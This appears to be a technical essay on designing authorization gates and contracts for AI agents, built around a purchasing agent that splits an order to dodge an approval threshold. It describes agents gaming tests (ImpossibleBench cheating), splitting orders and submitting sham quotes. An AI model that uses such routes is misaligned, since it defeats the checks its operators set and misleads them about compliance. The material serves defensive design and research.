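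Proving the formula doesn't show that Safe(*w*) captures what the parties wanted. If the family forgot about matching dates when it wrote the clauses, it may forget them again when it writes down what the clauses should protect.

A request can also meet a numerical limit without serving the limit's purpose. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example session, the travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays a commission. The gate rejects the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent then requests one and gets 5 out of 10, below the contract's minimum of 7. If the rating had been 7, the gate would have accepted the booking, even with a better hotel available at the same price. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that a hotel could raise its rating by tailoring its description to the model that rates it, without improving the hotel itself.

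### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied this behaviour mostly with learned classifiers, under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A school that selected pupils by the number of books their parents own would give parents a reason to buy books that nobody reads.

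They describe the situation as a game between two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a classifier *f* that returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The second, called Contestant, has facts *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is the result minus the cost, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2. A rejected Contestant therefore looks for

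$$y^* = \arg\min_{y:\ f(y) = 1} c(x, y)$$

and makes the change if it costs less than 2. Apart from the facts that must stay fixed, this is the formula for the cheapest remedy. A gate that computes the cheapest remedy for every refused requester is doing Contestant's work.

Jury wants its decisions to match the true classification of the facts before anyone changed them, and it can allow for those changes when it sets its rule. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 to get a place. A cut-off of 100 would admit children from homes that started with only 50 books, so the school sets it at 150, which only homes that started with at least 100 will reach. The school now admits the children it wanted, but a family with 100 books has to buy 50 that it will never read.

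Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently when the cost has a simple form, such as the price of the additional books. For general costs, even approximating the best result is NP-hard. They tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed the system only a little, and still did when the assumed costs were partly wrong.

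Tightening a rule can obstruct legitimate requests. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) point out in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that classifiers built to resist every change can be too conservative and burden society. If the company lowered the approval threshold to $2,500, the purchasing agent could still avoid it by placing three orders of four monitors, at $1,800 per order, and finish in 3.2 hours. Someone who needed only six monitors would now need a manager's approval.

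### Gaming and improvement

Jury's aim fits the case of the unread books, since buying them does nothing for a child's schooling. But a gate's operator often wants people to respond to its rules. A supplier that repairs its security faults to pass a review has also changed the facts about itself to get accepted, and the company is better off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore ask when a rule can make people choose the effort that the operator wants. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort between several actions. The operator can't see the actions, only the features that they produce. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test, or look up homework answers. Suppose that an hour of each has these effects:

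| One hour spent | Points on the test | Points on homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Looking up homework answers | 0 | 3 |

If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5, so studying is the best choice. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points and becomes the best choice. Studying is the best choice as long as each part counts for less than two thirds of the grade.

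Now suppose that an hour of either shortcut yields 5 points instead of 3. A student who replaces an hour of studying with half an hour of each shortcut gets 2.5 points on both the test and the homework, instead of 2. No weighting of the two can make studying worthwhile, because the shortcuts earn more points on both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, if a person can raise the features by shifting effort from wanted actions to unwanted ones, no rule that rewards higher features will produce the wanted effort. If no such shift exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

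The split is an extreme case of such a shift. Each of the two orders looks exactly like a genuine order for six monitors. A rule that uses only the facts of one order and admits a genuine order with a single quote must also admit both orders in the split. To block the split, the company can require approval for every small order, including genuine ones, or have the gate check more than one order at a time.

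To define the difference between gaming and improvement, Miller and colleagues use causes. Let *Y* be the property that matters. A rule *f* encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise *Y* on average:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,] > 0$$

A decision rule encourages gaming when it rewards something that predicts the desired quality but doesn't cause it. In one example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will change the company's decision without improving the applicants' programming. The two cases can look the same in the company's data on past applicants.

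Clause 2 contains both relationships. A review makes the supplier safer if the reviewer finds faults and the supplier fixes them. Adding the supplier's name to the list changes the gate's decision but not the supplier.

Testing only for a sign of a property can still do good. Miller and colleagues give a case in which the rule tests only an effect of the property, and people improve the property anyway because that makes the effect easier to produce. The result depends on which route takes less effort. Clause 3 would work well if asking a second firm for a price took less time than placing a second order. But asking takes 2 hours and placing a second order takes 0.1 hours, so the clause encourages people to split the order.

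Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which facts cause which. Intuition can mislead here. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds like it would.

### Remedies that improve nothing

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) applies the same distinction to computed remedies. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent Covid test if a model predicts that they are not infected. The prediction depends partly on symptoms, so an easy way to get in is to suppress a cough with cough drops, which leaves the visitor as infectious as before.

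They replace the condition that the model must accept the person with the condition that the person's real situation must probably improve. For a person with facts *x*, their method looks for

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid \text{do}(a),\, x) \geq \gamma$$

Here *Y* = 1 means that the person really has the desired property, such as being free of infection, and γ is the required confidence. The term do(*a*) means carrying out the action *a*. This term matters because people who do not cough are less likely to be infected, but stopping a cough does not cure an infection.

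Acceptance then follows from improvement, provided the model remains accurate after people act. If the model accepts anyone whose score is above *t*, a person who follows the advice has a probability of at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of being accepted. For γ = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, this minimum is 90%.

König and colleagues compared their method with two standard ones on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In the three datasets where gaming was possible and worthwhile, the standard methods almost never led to improvement. In one of these, an employer predicts programming skill from facts such as degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The standard methods suggested only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more commits (saved changes to code). König and colleagues' method suggested getting a degree or more work experience, which takes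 much more effort but makes the applicant a better programmer.

The empty remedies from the standard advice also often failed under other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy. People who followed the improving advice were accepted almost as often by these models as by the original. This matters because operators regularly retrain their models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) formally requires that an updated model accept anyone who followed a remedy that worked under the original, however much of the new training data comes from people who acted on such advice.

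An operator who promises to honour a remedy must therefore be sure that it improves something. König and colleagues observe that guaranteeing a remedy that improves nothing commits the operator to wrong decisions. If the company had recommended the split and guaranteed its remedies for 60 days, it would have to keep admitting split orders for 60 days after noticing the mistake.

The method's main limitation is that it requires knowledge of causes, which is rarely available and which the experiments assumed was correct. A company that writes its own contract is in a better position than an employer trying to predict skill, because it can ask whoever wrote each clause what the clause is for.

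### The same two orders, for different reasons

Suppose the gate's log shows two orders for six monitors, placed a minute apart. The agent may have known what the approval was for and deliberately split the purchase to keep it from a manager, but formal compliance need not involve any intention to deceive.

Another agent might place the same orders in good faith. Its instructions were to get twelve monitors as quickly as the contract allows, and the contract has no rule about dividing a purchase. It might even have followed the gate's recommended remedy, in which case it would be odd to blame the agent. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage. That definition covers both agents, although only the first was evading anything.

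In other cases the clause itself is the problem. Nobody gains from a flight and a hotel in different cities, and an agent that books them has probably treated each clause separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a more serious example from Virginia Eubanks's work on child welfare. A tool for predicting risk to children counted a family's use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid help they need for fear of a high score. These families would not be cheating, but the rule would encourage behaviour that its operator had no reason to want.

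Finally, there may be nothing wrong. Two departments may each have needed six monitors and happened to order them on the same morning.

The gate's records look the same in all these cases, but the right response differs. The company might restrict an agent that evades approvals, give clearer instructions to one that takes the rules literally, and rewrite a clause that refers to orders when it should refer to purchases. Treating every case as evasion would punish honest requesters and leave the faulty clause in place.

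The operator usually decides what counts as gaming, and may decide in its own favour. Miller and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good or bad for the operator, and they cite work arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a decision. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. For example, an applicant is right to work around an unlawful question on a form, even though this defeats the question's purpose.

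### Evidence from AI agents

AI agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with programming tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass the tests, so any pass is proof of cheating. Frontier models frequently passed, and stronger models generally cheated more. A set of tests is much like a contract, in that both consist of written conditions that a program evaluates in place of something harder to check.

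The design of *ImpossibleBench* makes cheating easy to identify, but it also leaves no honest way to succeed. The purchasing agent, by contrast, has an honest remedy that takes six hours. The benchmark's results are therefore most relevant to refusals with no remedy, where an agent that keeps trying can succeed only by defeating a clause. They don't show how often an agent would choose an empty remedy over an honest one that takes longer.

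Sarkar's experiment with logic puzzles suggests that a better explanation makes cheating less likely. A model that had given false solutions to unsolvable puzzles mostly stopped once it was told which constraints conflicted. An instruction that came with this information may account for part of the change.

Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiment provides a comparison closer to a real gate. A language model judge read each finished run and flagged those in which an executed call seemed to break the benchmark's written policy. The gate enforces only the part of that policy that its developers could turn into formal rules, so a flagged run may contain a call that followed the rules but broke the policy. The judge flagged 131 of 1,346 runs (9.7%) without a gate, 75 of 1,346 (5.6%) with a gate that returned bare denials, and 88 of 1,349 (6.5%) with a gate that returned feedback.

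The gate had admitted every flagged call in the last two groups. The difference between them is what one would expect if explanations taught agents to comply in form only, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). If the runs are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of nearly three. An experiment would need roughly 10,000 runs in each group to detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. The gate with feedback clearly reduced the share of flagged runs compared with no gate (p = 0.002).

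Sankar and colleagues also sorted the flagged calls by the reason for the flag:

| Reason for the flag | Bare denials | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, although the gate had a recorded confirmation | 33 | 38 |
| Facts that the gate could read and the judge could not | 15 | 22 |
| No formal rule: transfer to a human | 12 | 11 |
| No formal rule: consent to an action that needed no confirmation | 11 | 7 |
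| No formal rule: sequence of the customer's requests | 9 | 14 |
| No formal rule: other | 3 | 2 |
| The call only read data | 2 | 3 |
| All flagged calls | 85 | 97 |

If feedback had led agents to exploit gaps in the rules, calls that no formal rule covers should have become more common, but there were 35 with bare denials and 34 with feedback. The increase in flags came almost entirely from the first two rows, where the gate had evidence that the judge lacked, so many of those flags were probably the judge's mistakes.

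Some of the flags do point to formal compliance. When Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 runs with feedback, they found requirements that the formal rules had left out, including a limit on how much extra data a phone customer could buy in total. A gate without that limit can admit several purchases that are each acceptable but together exceed it, just as it can admit two orders for six monitors. In a few other runs, the recorded confirmation was wrong. One recorded approval left out the spending limit the customer had set. The gate required consent and had a record of it, but the customer had not agreed to that payment. A separate model had produced the record from the conversation, so the error did not come from the agent gaming the check.

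These figures are rough, partly because the judge was one of the five models in the experiment and graded its own runs along with the others. Nobody sorted the flags by what the agent was trying to do, so the figures don't distinguish evasion from a literal reading or an honest mistake. To answer the question directly, an experimenter would give agents tasks with both an honest remedy and an easier one that complies only in form, vary only the text of the refusal, and have someone with access to all the evidence judge whether each admitted request served the purpose of the clauses.

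### Why secrecy is a weak defence

Hardt and colleagues conclude that keeping the rules secret is not a robust way to prevent gaming, though they acknowledge that operators often give this as their reason for hiding classifiers, especially in credit scoring. Information leaks, and outsiders can often learn a rule by watching its decisions. The law may also require disclosure.

Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders, who know how the system works, over outsiders. An agent that orders equipment every week will learn which totals go through without an approval, which gives it an advantage over a new employee's agent. They also reject the opposite extreme, a rule that nothing a person does can affect, because it would give nobody a reason to improve, even though it would be impossible to game.

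*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the facts it uses. Honest requesters are often in that position. A supplier that doesn't know what security reviewers test may spend money on the wrong improvements.

For the monitors, a bare denial makes the honest remedy harder to find than the empty one. The gate refuses the order until all three steps of the honest remedy are complete, so an agent that has completed two gets the same denial as one that has done nothing. But an agent that doesn't know why its order failed may well try a smaller order or a different supplier, and once it tries both together, the gate admits six monitors. The agent can then order six more without ever learning that the company wanted an approval or a second quote.

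Secrecy still has some value. Hardt and colleagues leave open that a classifier may sometimes need secrecy to perform well, and an exact threshold helps an agent that has already decided to split an order. The company could report that an order of this size needs approval and leave out the $5,000 figure. That would slow an agent placing its first order, but one that orders equipment regularly could soon work out the figure from its own results.

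## Writing checks and remedies that are hard to satisfy emptily

Hiding a threshold only slows down an agent that wants to get around it. To prevent compliance in form only, a builder has to change what the gate checks and what it recommends. Seven design choices help, but each delays or blocks some honest requests, and none prevents every workaround.

### 1. Check evidence instead of claims

A gate that relies on trusted evidence can still ask the requester for a statement, as long as the statement can only count against the request. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe such a layer in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*. The agent submits a form with each tool call, giving the purpose, the resource, the largest amount involved, the destination and any untrusted documents it has read. The server compares the form with its own records. A contradiction leads to a denial, and missing evidence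 or high declared uncertainty sends the call to a person. A matching form gives the agent no new permissions.

Amounts have to satisfy two inequalities. Let *b(x)* be the amount in the call, *b(e)* the limit that the agent declared, and *b(C)* the most that the user's request covers. Then

$$b(x) \le b(e) \le b(C)$$

An agent told to buy 12 monitors therefore can't order 15, whatever it declares. It can still order six and then another six, because the check covers one call at a time.

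The layer admitted none of 96 test cases with a clear contradiction. Zhu and Wang wrote those cases themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its specification but is weak evidence about real attacks. On 12 attacks adapted from an existing benchmark, other controls had already kept every call from running automatically, and the layer only turned those results into outright denials. The extra form also burdens honest agents, since a missing reference sends a call to review and an outdated one gets it denied.

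Approvals need similar care. Sankar and colleagues tie each single-use confirmation to one exact action and to the records at that moment, so it stops working if either changes. The purchasing agent lost an hour to this kind of rule when the price rose by $15 a monitor. A genuine record can also fail to show anything useful, as when a second quote comes from a firm that never wanted the sale.

### 2. Attach clauses to effects

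A clause that names a tool or a type of form misses other ways to do the same thing. Clause 1 applies to orders, but the company cares about spending, and an agent could commit the same $5,400 through a lease or by extending an old order. The clause should cover any commitment of more than $5,000.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, apply this idea to an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses and may only read pages at the client's own addresses. In their example, one of those pages redirects the agent to an address outside the client's domain. A rule that allowed the tool "fetch a page" would permit both requests. Their monitor treats each network request as a separate event with a destination and a method, so it admits the first request and blocks the second, whatever the agent's reasons.

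For their second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues described the effects of 199 tools, such as reading a record or placing a trade, and required a matching grant for every effect. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%. That drop makes the design look better than it is, because the agents had almost no authority to change anything and so also failed most harmless tasks. The telecom tasks are a fairer test, since harmless ones rarely involved a change. In telecom, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents still completed about 75% of the harmless tasks.

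Describing every tool takes work, and some tools are hard to describe. Of the calls that the gate stopped during attacks, 13% used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands. The gate also has to be placed where it can observe the effect. David and colleagues point out that a monitor in the operating system can detect an encrypted connection, but not whether the request inside it reads or writes. The gate also does not cover harmful content in a permitted request, and they leave that to checks that carry no guarantee.

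### 3. Check totals over time

To stop a requester from dividing one large action into small ones, a clause can add each new request to the earlier ones. In David and colleagues' contracts, an event *e* that follows events *e₁* to *eₙ* must keep every resource *r* within its budget *B(r)*:

$$\text{cost}_r(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{cost}_r(e_j) \le B(r)$$

A running counter makes this quick to check. Their budget covers a whole job. They also discuss extending it to a moving window, such as the last 30 days, but leave that extension out of their machine-checked proofs.

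Checking for suspicious patterns is weaker than keeping a running total. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an attacker who makes five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below a $5,000 limit for a second approval. Its rule flags three or more transfers to the same destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. This catches the five transfers but would miss two orders for six monitors. A running total would require approval from the second transfer or order onwards.

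The total also has to include every request from the same person or company, whichever account makes it. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, designs a policy that charges companies for their agents' risky actions. In one example, each account can refund $100 free and pays 50 cents for every dollar above that, so refunding $1,000 through ten accounts costs nothing. If the policy instead charges 50 cents a dollar on the combined total, the company pays $500 however it divides the refund. Chen proves that splitting can't lower such a charge if the insurer can recognise every account, session and helper agent under the same control.

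That condition is hard to meet when agents delegate to each other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes judging each action against the whole chain of delegation behind it, not just the last caller. With a record of that chain, a purchasing gate could charge an order to the department that wanted it, even if a helper agent placed it.

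Totals hinder departments that buy often, because their ordinary small orders reach the limit too. An agent can also get both of its orders through by waiting 31 days between them.

### 4. Offer only remedies that change the underlying fact

König and colleagues' standard for a good remedy, that it should probably improve the real situation, works for written contracts too. A simple test is to ask the author of each clause whether its purpose would be served if every refused requester followed the advice. The answers tell the builder which changes the search may use:

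| Fact | A remedy may suggest | A remedy may not suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | A lower price | A smaller order, with the rest ordered separately |
| Supplier | A listed supplier, or a review of the current one | Listing the current supplier without a review |
| Quotes | A price from an independent firm | A price from a firm with the same owner |
| Department, date, product category | Correcting a mistake | Any other change |

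These markings prevent the gate from recommending the split, which would otherwise be the smallest change it could suggest. They sometimes hide a legitimate option. A department that could manage with six monitors would not learn that six need no approval, although it could submit a new request with a new goal. The markings control only what the gate recommends, so an agent that comes up with the split on its own can still get the orders admitted until someone fixes the clause.

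### 5. Let a remedy change the request, never the threshold

A gate could also reduce refusals by loosening its own limits. Marín and Chaudhary argue that no automatic process should be able to do this. Their system measures how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from normal and compares the drift *d* with a threshold *τ*. The safety margin is

$$\frac{\tau - d}{\tau}$$

With a drift of 0.08 and a threshold of 0.085, the margin is about 6%. If an attacker gets the system to double the threshold, the margin rises to 53%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. In this design, automatic changes can therefore only tighten a threshold or stop the agent.

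The same reasoning counts against any contract that relaxes after a violation. Suppose the company's gate raised its limits by 10% after each refusal, on the assumption that they were too strict. After a single refusal the approval threshold would be $5,500, and the order for twelve monitors would no longer need a manager. After seven refusals it would no longer need a second quote. A requester would gain by breaking the rules on purpose. A company may have good reasons to raise a limit, such as higher prices, but a person should do that in a new version of the contract, not in response to a pending request.

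Marín and Chaudhary support the rule with argument and worked cases, but no experiment. Its drawback is that a threshold the system tightened by mistake stays tight until an operator resets it. They describe how this can go wrong for a group with few past records. Sparse data leads to strict thresholds, which lead to more refusals, which then seem to justify the strictness. Because the system can only tighten thresholds, it cannot break this loop on its own.

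They also object to emergency overrides, because a thief who obtains the override can loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. This is a fair objection to written exceptions, such as one for a sole supplier who refuses a review. But if each exception covers a single order and then expires, a thief gains only one purchase, and every other order must still meet the full contract.

### 6. Send doubtful cases to a person and audit what passed

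Tallam argues that a gate that supervises agents needs more options than "allow" and "deny", and adds six: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's authority, modify the action, defer it, and roll it back. Escalation is the most useful of these against compliance in form only, because a person can ask what a purchase is for. Good cases to escalate are orders just below a threshold, a second order for the same item soon after a refusal, and two quotes from the same address.

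The main drawback of human review is the time it takes reviewers. Zhu and Wang warn that an attacker could flood the review queue, or use detailed feedback to learn what gets through. They suggest rate limits and less specific messages. They also require the gate to reload all the facts after a person approves, in case something changed while the request was waiting. They tested the step that creates a draft for review, but not the approval that follows.

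Review before the action misses every request that looks ordinary, including those that comply only in form. People complain when they are refused, but not when an empty request succeeds, so the company has to look for these requests itself. Each month it could draw a random sample of admitted purchases and have someone uninvolved check whether a manager considered each large one and whether anyone compared prices. The auditor should first group orders that belong to the same purchase, because each half of a split order looks fine on its own.

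The sample can be modest. Checking 60 randomly chosen purchases takes 15 hours at a quarter of an hour each, and if none is empty, the true share is probably below 5%. If 2% of purchases are empty, the company needs to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking a separate sample of suspicious purchases will find more cases per hour, but the company can't use that sample to estimate how common they are. An audit also comes after the fact, when the company may be able to return monitors but can't take back a confidential file.

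### 7. Make misreporting expensive

Some facts, such as who really owns a supplier, may only come to light in an audit. A penalty can then discourage false statements. Chen works out how large it must be for a company that insures one AI model and secretly runs a less reliable one. Let θ be the true model and *r* the one reported. Let Δ be what the company gains by the false report, and *q* the probability that the insurer detects it. Truthful reporting is always at least as good as lying if and only if the penalty κ for each report *r* satisfies

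$$\kappa_r \ge \max_{\theta \ne r:\ q_{\theta r} > 0} \frac{\max(\Delta_{\theta r},\, 0)}{q_{\theta r}}$$

The penalty has to deter whoever gains most from lying relative to the risk of detection. The proof assumes that every profitable lie has some chance of being detected, because no penalty deters a lie that is certain to go unnoticed. It also assumes that a truthful report never triggers a penalty.

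By analogy, the same arithmetic applies to quotes. Suppose an agent can get a sham quote in 0.1 hours instead of a real one in 2 hours, and claims that the firm is independent. It saves 1.9 hours. The penalty must then be worth at least 19 hours (1.9 / 0.1) if audits detect one sham in ten, or 3.8 hours if they detect half. The company could impose the larger penalty by having a person place the department's next ten orders, at about two hours each. The penalty has to fall on the department because a language model has no reason to avoid it.

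Mistaken accusations make penalties less attractive. If audits also led to penalties for 2% of honest quotes, the penalty would have to rise to 1.9 / (0.10 − 0.02), or about 24 hours, and each honest order would lose almost half an hour on average. It is therefore better to improve detection than to make penalties harsher. A penalty for lying also can't stop the split order, because it involves no false statement.

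Chen also warns that a company can gain from an unreliable model if the insurer treats requests the gate can't read as safe and charges nothing for them. The company gains whenever the charge it avoids exceeds the value of the lost work plus the cost of the failure, which was true in 45 of the 48 combinations of business assumptions that Chen tried. A fee for each unreadable request can remove the incentive. Likewise, at a purchasing gate, leaving a field blank should never be easier than filling it in truthfully.

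### The repaired purchase contract

The company can now repair its contract in two steps. First, it applies clauses 1 and 3 to everything a department has bought in the same product category in the last 30 days, including the new order. A second order for six monitors then brings the total to $5,400 and needs both an approval and a second quote, so splitting the purchase no longer saves time.

The search immediately finds another empty route. A firm with the same owner as the supplier can satisfy clause 3 by sending a higher quote, which takes 0.1 hours of work. This route was already available, but splitting the order was quicker. In the second step, the gate therefore counts a quote only if the firm confirms it directly to the company and the company's own records show that the firm has a different owner from the supplier.

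| Contract | Cheapest way to get twelve monitors | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Listed supplier, two orders for six | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 |
| With a 30-day total | Listed supplier, approval, sham quote | 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1 |
| With a 30-day total and verified quotes | Listed supplier, approval, real quote | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |

Both steps are necessary, because verified quotes without the total would still allow the 3.1-hour split. Even the repaired contract has a gap, because an agent can order six monitors immediately and only the next six need a manager's approval and a price comparison. If the manager refuses, the company has already bought half the monitors.

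To estimate how many honest orders these changes would delay, suppose that 30 departments place 130 honest orders in a typical 30 days, evenly spaced. Sixteen departments each place five orders of $550. Four each place ten orders of $550, half for furniture and half for electronics. The other ten each place one $4,000 order, for which they already get two quotes.

| Change | Honest orders delayed |
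|---|---|
| One total for the whole company | 130 |
| One total per department | 40 |
| One total per department and product category | 0 |
| Verified quotes, if three firms are slow to confirm | 3 |

A company-wide total is as disruptive as requiring approval for every order. With one total per department, all 40 orders from the four busy departments need an approval and a second quote, which adds 3 hours to each, or 120 hours in all. Splitting each department's total by category removes that burden here, though a real purchasing log will be less tidy. The split also gives agents a reason to describe monitors as furniture, so the category should come from the supplier's catalogue, not the agent.

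### What no clause can guarantee

A proof that the gate enforces its contract applies only to the contract as written. Sankar and colleagues drafted their formal rules with help from a language model and corrected them by hand, and they acknowledge that the proofs can't reveal mistakes made at that stage. As a partial solution, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having AI agents draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but are useless. Such a search might have found the split order before anyone used it. Ciliberto's group has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to recognise a bad outcome. The same search would also help people looking for loopholes.

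A company could instead ask a model to judge whether each request serves the purpose of the clauses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are empty, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 empty requests and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The model would be accurate enough to choose requests for a person to read, but not to deny requests automatically. Requesters can also tailor their evidence to such a model, so Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing it on borderline and hostile examples, fixing in advance what evidence it sees, and limiting repeated attempts to get a favourable verdict.

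### A review checklist

Before a contract takes effect, its reviewer should be able to answer these questions:

1. What is each clause for, and what request would pass it and defeat that purpose?
2. Can the requester, or anyone working for it, write to a system that the gate reads?
3. Which other actions have the same effect as the one in the clause?
4. Could several small requests achieve what the gate would refuse as one, and would their total count against the same person or department?
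5. Does the cheapest remedy for each of last month's refusals serve the purpose of the clauses? The answer may change after every repair.
6. Can anything that a requester does cause a limit to rise?
7. How many doubtful cases can reviewers read properly in a day, and do the rest wait or go through?
8. How likely is an audit to detect a false claim, and is the penalty large enough for that probability?
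9. How many of last month's honest requests would each clause have delayed, and for how long?

Once the gate is running, its operator needs measurements of empty successes as well as of harm to honest requesters.

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Orders just below and just above each threshold | Many more at $2,900 to $3,000 than at $3,000 to $3,100 |
| What changes between a refusal and the next attempt | Size, date or category, but no new approval or quote |
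| Second quotes | The same few firms supply them and never win an order |
| Time that managers take to approve | Most approvals arrive within seconds |
| Random audits of admitted purchases | The share that defeats a clause's purpose is rising |
| Exceptions granted | One supplier or department receives most of them |
| Honest orders delayed, and hours lost | Both rise after a new clause, while audits find no fewer empty purchases |
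| Requests abandoned after a refusal | Departments stop asking, or buy outside the system |
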